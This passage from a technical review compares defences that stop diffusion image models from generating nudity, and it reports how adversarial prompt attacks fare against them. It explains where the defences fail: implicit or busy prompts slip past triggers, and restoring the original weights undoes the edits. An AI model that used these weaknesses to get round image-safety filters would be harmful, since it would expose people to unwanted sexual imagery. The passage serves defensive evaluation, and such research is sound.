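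$$-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\overline{\log\left(1 - D(h^c)\right)} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\overline{\left(1 - \cos(h^a_{\text{new}}, h^a_{\text{old}})\right)},$$

where the bars are averages over tokens. The first term rewards the encoder when $D$ mistakes concept prompts for harmless ones, and the second keeps the harmless prompts in place. The discriminator and the encoder take turns to train, for about five seconds in total on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

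The paper supports this design with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the edited model draws nudity from a concept prompt, and $R_a$ the same for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d,$$

where $d$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier in a given class can find between the two groups of embeddings. The image model receives only the embedding, so it acts like a classifier too. If no classifier can tell the groups apart, the image model can't either, and it will draw nudity equally rarely for both.

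The bound applies only to prompts like those in the concept group. TEA's training set has 50 concept prompts, which a language model wrote to contain explicit content, so the bound gives no guarantee for prompts that only imply such content. The bound also requires that no classifier in the class can separate the groups, but training only requires that one small network fail to separate them.

With TEA, Farashah and colleagues counted only 8 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts, a reduction of more than 99%. So an encoder trained on openly sexual prompts can generalise to many prompts that people wrote for other purposes.

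In one experiment, they restricted the first term of the loss to the tokens that name the concept. MMA-Diffusion's success rate rose from 1.2% to 28.3%, although Ring-A-Bell still never succeeded. The other tokens had evidently kept enough of the concept's meaning for the image model to use, as we would expect from the account of the end-of-text vectors.

### Newer models with several encoders

Farashah and colleagues compared TEA with DES on three models. The table gives the average success rate, measured with NudeNet, of published prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D.

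| Model | No defence | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 42.8% | 24.9% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 66.2% | 31.8% | 24.5% |

The two methods perform equally well on the oldest model, but both do worse on the newer ones, which also use T5. For FLUX, the team reused the encoders it had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so TEA might do better with encoders trained for FLUX itself.

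The result for DES on FLUX is much worse than its developers reported. Their abstract gives 9.47%, and the four rates in their table average 8.86%. Their tests used somewhat different prompts and a different training run. I2P results for DES on FLUX would be more useful for judging implicit prompts. DES takes 90 seconds to train on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on FLUX, T5 alone needed 160 minutes for each of two passes through the data on Ahn and Jung's hardware.

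NudeNet also seems to exaggerate the failures on FLUX, because it flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people. When Farashah and colleagues checked the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, TEA's failure rate fell from 12.2% to 0.3% on MMA-Diffusion and from 48.1% to 16.5% on Ring-A-Bell. The undefended model's rates also fell, from 67.9% to 11.5% on MMA-Diffusion and from 72.2% to 46.8% on Ring-A-Bell. Ring-A-Bell remains the most successful of the three attacks against TEA on FLUX by both measures.

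If a developer distributes the model's weights, a user can undo an edit to the text encoder by putting the original encoder back, because Stable Diffusion stores the encoder separately and the image model can still generate the concept. Yin and colleagues treat the same modularity as an advantage. They moved S-GRACE's encoder into three related models, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 83–96% to 23–44%. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, and they leave resistance to retraining for future work.

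### When a low attack rate means a damaged model

In two experiments, Yin and colleagues reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to zero by switching off parts of S-GRACE's training loss. The CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 16.04 without the term that keeps a found input near its own meaning, and to 16.70 without the term that protects harmless prompts. The researchers call such robustness trivial because neither model could still generate coherent pictures.

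The original model scores 31.34, about 15 points above these ruined models. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE each lose about 2 points. Ahn and Jung, and Farashah and colleagues, also found a loss of more than 2 points for AdvUnlearn, but only about 1 for DES. Farashah and colleagues found a loss of 0.7 for TEA. Receler loses just 0.3, but it let through more human-written prompts than any other defence in the S-GRACE comparison.

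The same trade-off appears when the settings of a single method change. In one test, Farashah and colleagues quadrupled the weight on preserving harmless prompts. The CLIP score rose from 30.34 to 30.97, but MMA-Diffusion's success rate rose from 1.9% to 11.2%. In S-GRACE, training against twice as many embeddings lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by less than a percentage point, to 12.0%, but raised FID from 15.0 to 16.0.

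The damage is easier to see in celebrity erasure, where an image with no face counts as a success. After AdvUnlearn erased one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of the images meant to show that person. After DES erased ten celebrities, it found a face in 75.2%. With TEA the figure was at least 96.8%, so TEA's low recognition rates mostly come from faces that the recogniser no longer identified.

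Tests on everyday captions can miss this kind of damage. DES has a better FID than the original model, 15.44 compared with 16.57, although its pictures match their captions slightly less well. The harmless prompts most at risk are those close to nudity, such as a swimmer on a beach or a mother feeding a baby, and DES is designed to let ambiguous embeddings move further than others. Few everyday captions describe such scenes, so an average over thousands of captions would barely change even if the model handled those scenes badly.

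## Defences that act on the image instead of the text

No developer can list every phrase that implies nudity, but the pictures those phrases lead to look much alike. Whatever the user typed, a half-finished picture of a naked body contains skin and the outline of a body. SafeGen uses this similarity by training the model to spoil pictures of naked bodies, so developers don't have to find the prompts that produce them.

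SafeGen changes the model's weights. Three later methods leave the weights alone and correct the picture while it forms.

### SafeGen: censoring without a prompt

SafeGen trains the U-Net on 100 triplets. Each contains an explicit picture, a copy of it with a coarse mosaic over the explicit areas, and an ordinary photograph of people. A program adds the mosaics. The prompt is always empty during training, so the U-Net has only the noisy picture to work from.

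Let $z^n$, $z^m$ and $z^b$ be the latents of the explicit, mosaic and harmless pictures, and $\epsilon$ the noise added to them. For a single noise level, and without the scaling factors that a real scheduler uses, the two losses are roughly

$$L_m = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^n_t, t) - (\epsilon + z^n_0 - z^m_0)\rVert^2, \qquad L_p = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^b_t, t) - \epsilon\rVert^2.$$

The preservation loss $L_p$ is the ordinary training loss, so it keeps harmless pictures unchanged. In the censoring loss $L_m$, the target is the noise plus the difference between the explicit picture and its censored copy. The scheduler subtracts the U-Net's prediction, which removes the explicit content along with the noise and leaves the mosaic-censored picture.

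Suppose a developer wants to censor rain in this way. One number in the latent is 0.8 for the rainy picture and 0.3 for the censored copy, and the added noise is 0.1. The noisy value is 0.9, and the target is 0.6, which is the noise plus the 0.5 difference between the two pictures. Subtracting the target from the noisy value leaves 0.3, the censored value.

Training minimises $0.1\,L_m + 0.9\,L_p$ for 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues also tried giving the censoring loss, $L_m$, up to half of the total weight. This did not consistently improve removal, and it made images from harmless prompts match their captions less well.

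SafeGen changes only the query, key and value matrices of self-attention. Li and colleagues chose these layers because self-attention relates every part of a picture to every other part, which should help the model locate a body. They report that editing self-attention alone worked better than editing all the layers that don't use the text. ESD-u also edits layers that don't use the text, but it generates its training pictures from the word "nudity". SafeGen trains on real pictures and uses no words.

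### Why the edit affects prompted images

Li and colleagues argue that training with an empty prompt helps even when users type their own, because classifier-free guidance includes a text-free prediction at every step. If that prediction can no longer complete explicit content, they say, an unsafe prompt loses its effect.

The guidance formula shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the edit changes the text-free prediction by $\delta_0$ and the prediction for the prompt by $\delta_c$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction changes by

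$$\delta_0 + 7.5\,(\delta_c - \delta_0) = 7.5\,\delta_c - 6.5\,\delta_0.$$

The edit works because the U-Net uses the same self-attention weights for its predictions with and without the prompt. When both predictions change equally, the guided prediction changes by the same amount. If only the text-free prediction changed, the guided prediction would move away from the censored picture, 6.5 times as far as the text-free prediction moved. The change in the prompted prediction has to be at least 87% as large as the change in the text-free one, or guidance reverses the correction.

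SafeGen depends on an edit learned without text carrying over almost fully to predictions made with text. This is plausible because the self-attention layers receive a similar, partly formed image of a body in both cases. An implicit prompt also has no special advantage, since the correction depends on what is forming in the image and not on how close the prompt's embedding is to "nudity".

### How much nudity SafeGen removed

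Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the three sets of sexual prompts mentioned earlier: 931 from I2P, 400 from an automated search called SneakyPrompt, and 56,000 captions of pornographic pictures. They also tested it with 25,000 harmless captions from COCO. The eight baselines were the undefended model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, the safety checker, ESD and the four settings of SLD.

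They counted exposed body parts with NudeNet and reported the removal rate,

$$1 - \frac{\text{parts detected with the defence}}{\text{parts detected without it}}.$$

The table gives this rate for SafeGen and the strongest baselines. SneakyPrompt has one version with natural words and one with invented words.

| Defence | I2P | SneakyPrompt, natural | SneakyPrompt, invented | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
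| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.5% | 64.9% | 54.1% | 66.4% |
| Safety checker | 74.7% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| ESD | 63.9% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 74.4% |
| SLD, Max | 82.6% | 81.8% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| SafeGen | 92.7% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 99.4% reduction, comes from captions of pornographic pictures, where the number of detected body parts fell from 4,533 to 27. Those captions presumably often name what the pictures show, so SafeGen's 92.7% reduction on I2P is more relevant to implicit prompts. That is still a large improvement over ESD, which removed about 64% of the detected parts on I2P.

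The choice of training pictures hardly mattered. Across five random sets of 100 triplets, the images generated from the captions contained between 27 and 32 exposed body parts. Without the defence, the count was 4,533. That is oddly low for captions of pornographic pictures, at about one body part for every 12 captions, so it may come from a sample of the captions.

The results for SneakyPrompt's natural words are less consistent. SafeGen's removal rate is 98.2% in the main comparison but 92.8% in a test with 200 of the prompts. In the smaller test, adding ESD to SafeGen raised the rate to 96.0%, and combining SafeGen with SLD at Max raised it to 98.2%. Because this last figure is identical to the one in the main comparison, it is unclear whether the main figure is for SafeGen alone.

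### What SafeGen draws instead

The user study is important because a detector can't tell a clothed person from a ruined picture. The 82 participants judged 100 SafeGen images from adversarial prompts and called only 0.07% of them sexually explicit. They also judged images in which the tool that prepared SafeGen's training pictures had covered detected nudity with a mosaic, and they called 45.83% of those explicit. SafeGen must therefore hide much more of the picture than the mosaics in its training data did.

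The participants also rated how well pictures matched sexually explicit prompts, on a scale meant to run from 1 to 10. SafeGen's average was 0.16, which means its pictures had practically nothing to do with the prompts. The average is below 1 because some participants evidently entered zero. A provider may want this result when a prompt asks for pornography, but a novelist whose description of a bedroom happens to suggest nudity would also get a spoiled picture. ESD or SLD might have produced the same scene with the people clothed. Li and colleagues therefore suggest combining SafeGen with such methods.

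SafeGen only slightly degraded images generated from harmless prompts. On the COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 24.56 to 24.33 and FID rose from 20.05 to 20.31. SLD at Max did much worse, with a CLIP score of 23.03 and an FID of 27.57. Participants found that SafeGen had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 images from harmless prompts.

Even so, 1.4% would be 140 spoiled pictures in every 10,000, most of them probably of people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGen can censor nude sculptures, but report that adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the harmless training set reduced such mistakes.

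### Concept Corrector: checking a preview

A model can also correct a picture only when something unwanted has started to appear. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, do this by looking at a preview of the finished picture. At any step, the program can estimate the clean latent from the noisy one and the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

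During denoising, Concept Corrector decodes an estimate of the final image, and a vision-language model checks it for the unwanted concept without considering the prompt's wording. With 50 denoising steps, the checks come after steps 10 and 30. If the concept appears, Concept Corrector corrects the generation and lets it continue, whereas InGuard uses a similar estimate to stop the generation.

If the check finds nudity, the program changes cross-attention for the remaining steps. Let $p$ be the user's prompt, $p_n$ a description of a clothed person, and $M$ a mask over the image positions:

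$$O = (1-M)\,\mathrm{Attn}(z_t, p) + M\,\mathrm{Attn}(z_t, p_n)$$

The picture follows the replacement text where $M$ is 1 and the prompt elsewhere. After the early check, $M$ is 1 only at positions that match the name of the unwanted concept more closely than average. After the late check, $M$ is 1 everywhere, because few steps remain to change the picture.

The picture is clearer at a later check, but there is less time to correct it. With a single check after step 10, 12.0% of images still showed nudity, compared with 40.0% when the check came after step 30. Checking after both steps reduced the rate to 4.0%.

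Meng and colleagues ran their main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using human-written I2P prompts chosen because they reliably produced nudity. The adversarial prompts came from a Ring-A-Bell search that started from the same prompts.

| Defence | Nudity, human-written | Nudity, adversarial | CLIP score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | – | 31.73 |
| ESD | 45.0% | 71% | 31.59 |
| RECE | 2.0% | 3% | 29.81 |
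| SLD, Max | 3.5% | 9% | 28.91 |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0% | 5% | 30.81 |

Concept Corrector removed about as much nudity as RECE and SLD but did less damage to harmless images. It changes an image only when a check finds something to erase, so the fall in its CLIP score must come from corrections to harmless images. Some of these corrections may have been false alarms, and others may have been correct but unhelpful. The experiment erased birds and couches at the same time, and a living room may contain a couch that its caption doesn't mention.

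The mask limits this damage. Setting it to 1 everywhere after the early check too reduced nudity slightly further, to 3.5%, but lowered the CLIP score of the corrected images from 26.51 to 20.88. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the full method reduced the share of images containing nudity from 50% to 9.5%.

### Concept Removal Guidance: measuring how much is there

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, do without a separate detector. Their method compares the U-Net's own predictions, as SLD does, and uses the same three: $\epsilon_0$ without text, $\epsilon_p$ for the prompt and $\epsilon_S$ for a list of unwanted terms. Each step contributes a score:

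$$\lVert\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if the prompt's prediction is closer to the one for the unwanted terms than to the text-free one. A running total $C$ combines a weighted average of the scores so far with the current score, which has a weight of $k/2$ and stands for what the finished picture is likely to contain. While $C$ stays below a threshold $\tau$, the program changes nothing. Above it, the program replaces $\epsilon_p$ with

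$$\epsilon_p - \omega\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0), \qquad \omega = \frac{C - \tau}{k\,\lVert\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0\rVert^2}.$$

This is the smallest change that brings $C$ down to the threshold $\tau$. Subtracting $\omega(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0)$ lowers $C$ by $k\omega\lVert\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0\rVert^2$, and setting that equal to the excess, $C - \tau$, gives $\omega$. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega$ by a factor above 1 because a somewhat larger correction proved more reliable.

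This defence pushes a picture harder when there is stronger evidence of unwanted content, so most harmless pictures should change little. A fixed negative prompt, by contrast, pushes every picture equally hard.

The method still needs words, since $\epsilon_S$ comes from seven sexual terms that the researchers chose. In their results, an ordinary negative prompt let through 33.8% of P4D's prompts, while SLD at Max let through 78.8%, even though the two use nearly the same formula. This suggests that the choice of words matters, and a list devoted to nudity may work better against nudity than SLD's broader one.

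### Example-based spatial guidance: correcting part of the picture

Kil and colleagues divide sexual content into narrower groups, such as naked bodies and sexual acts. For each group, a developer supplies keywords, example pictures and a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person".

The trigger is the cosine between the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture and the direction in which the unwanted concept would push it:

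$$\cos\left(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0,\; \epsilon_S - \epsilon_0\right) > \tau$$

Once the cosine passes the threshold, the correction stays on for the remaining steps. The program then uses attention maps to find the parts of the picture that match each group's keywords or example pictures. If two groups match the same position, the stronger match counts. With $M_f$ for the mask of group $f$, and $\epsilon_f^{\text{harm}}$ and $\epsilon_f^{\text{safe}}$ for the predictions from its keywords and its safe counterpart, the program adds

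$$s_h \sum_f M_f\left(\epsilon_f^{\text{safe}} - \epsilon_f^{\text{harm}}\right)$$

to the guided prediction, where $s_h$ sets the strength. This pushes the matching area away from nudity and towards clothing and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

The trigger mainly protects image quality. Without it, the method did equally well on I2P's sexual prompts, but the average CLIP score fell from 0.255 to 0.240. The example pictures made no difference for sexual content either, although they helped with self-harm and violence.

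### How the two triggers respond to a hint

The cosine and the distance score can give conflicting results. Suppose each prediction consists of two numbers, and the word "rain" shifts the prediction by (0.10, 0) from the text-free one.

| Prompt | Push | Distance score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas and puddles | (0.04, 0.03) | −0.002 | 0.80 |
| A crowded market in the rain | (0.08, 0.15) | 0.006 | 0.47 |

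The umbrella sentence shifts the prediction only slightly towards rain, so the prediction stays closer to the text-free one and the distance score is negative. Its cosine is high because a cosine ignores the size of the shift. The market prompt shifts the prediction further towards rain, but its other content lowers the cosine.

A faint implicit hint may therefore get past Concept Removal Guidance, and a long, busy prompt may get past example-based spatial guidance. The example doesn't predict how often either happens, because the real methods have tuned thresholds and many steps in which a hint can grow. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that highly implicit prompts, and attacks adapted to the defence, may get past their method.

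### Results on adversarial and metaphorical prompts

The table shows failure rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choi and colleagues counted any image that NudeNet scored above 0.6, and Kil and colleagues counted full violations, so the undefended rates differ.

| Prompt set | No defence (Choi) | Concept Removal Guidance | No defence (Kil) | Example-based spatial guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
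| Ring-A-Bell | 89.5–92.6% | 1.1–2.1% | 50.6% | 2.5% |
| P4D | 85.4% | 2.6% | 74.2% | 2.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 65.5% | 5.9% | 33.1% | 1.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 94.9% | 16.4% | 63.8% | 15.4% |

Both methods did far better than ESD on every prompt set except MMA-Diffusion, where ESD's rates were 24.2% in Choi and colleagues' test and 23.9% in the other test. MMA-Diffusion's prompts avoid openly sexual words, which may be why both methods did worst on them.

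With example-based spatial guidance, at most 1.4% of images on any of the sets lacked a recognisable person, so damage to the images does not explain its low rates. On the 60 human-written I2P prompts, 59 of its images were acceptable under Kil and colleagues' lenient count, compared with 41 for the undefended model.

On harmless captions, Concept Removal Guidance lowered the CLIP score only from 31.10 to 30.85, and example-based spatial guidance lowered it from 0.268 to 0.263 on a different scale. Concept Removal Guidance also produced images closer to the original model's than ESD did, with an FID of 36.05 compared with 53.39. ESD did slightly better than example-based spatial guidance in the same kind of comparison, at 4.91 to 6.31.

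Neither method depends on separate cross-attention layers, so both also work on Stable Diffusion 3. On that model, Concept Removal Guidance cut P4D's success rate from 67.5% to 6.0% and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 54.2% to 8.5%.

Metaphorical prompts remained much harder. Kil and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3 with all four categories of the MJA set. It raised the share of acceptable images from 26.0% to 51.0%, compared with 37.8% for RECE and 30.5% for UCE. With their method, nearly half of the images were still full violations or irrelevant to the prompt. These figures average sexual content with other subjects, so the result for nudity alone may be better or worse. They do suggest that methods that monitor the image still have trouble when their trigger or correction relies on predictions made from words.

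### What someone with the weights can undo

Like SLD's correction, Concept Corrector, Concept Removal Guidance and example-based spatial guidance are extra code outside the weights, so they are useful mainly to providers who host a model. The extra computation need not be a problem. Meng and colleagues report that Concept Corrector was 10.9% faster than SLD. In Kil and colleagues' test, example-based spatial guidance with 10 denoising steps matched or beat the other sampling-time methods with 50.

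SafeGen edits the model's weights, so omitting a piece of code doesn't remove the defence. But Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write any prompt but cannot change the model. As with an edited text encoder, someone with the weights could undo the edit by restoring the original matrices. Retraining might also undo it. The edit took only 1,000 steps and 100 triplets, so reversing it might not take much more, though this is a guess based on those figures.

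SafeGen's measurements also come from its own developers, who tested it on one older model. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use joint attention instead of separate self-attention layers. A developer could try the same training on the joint attention matrices for image positions, but an edit learned there with an empty prompt might not work as well on images generated from a prompt.
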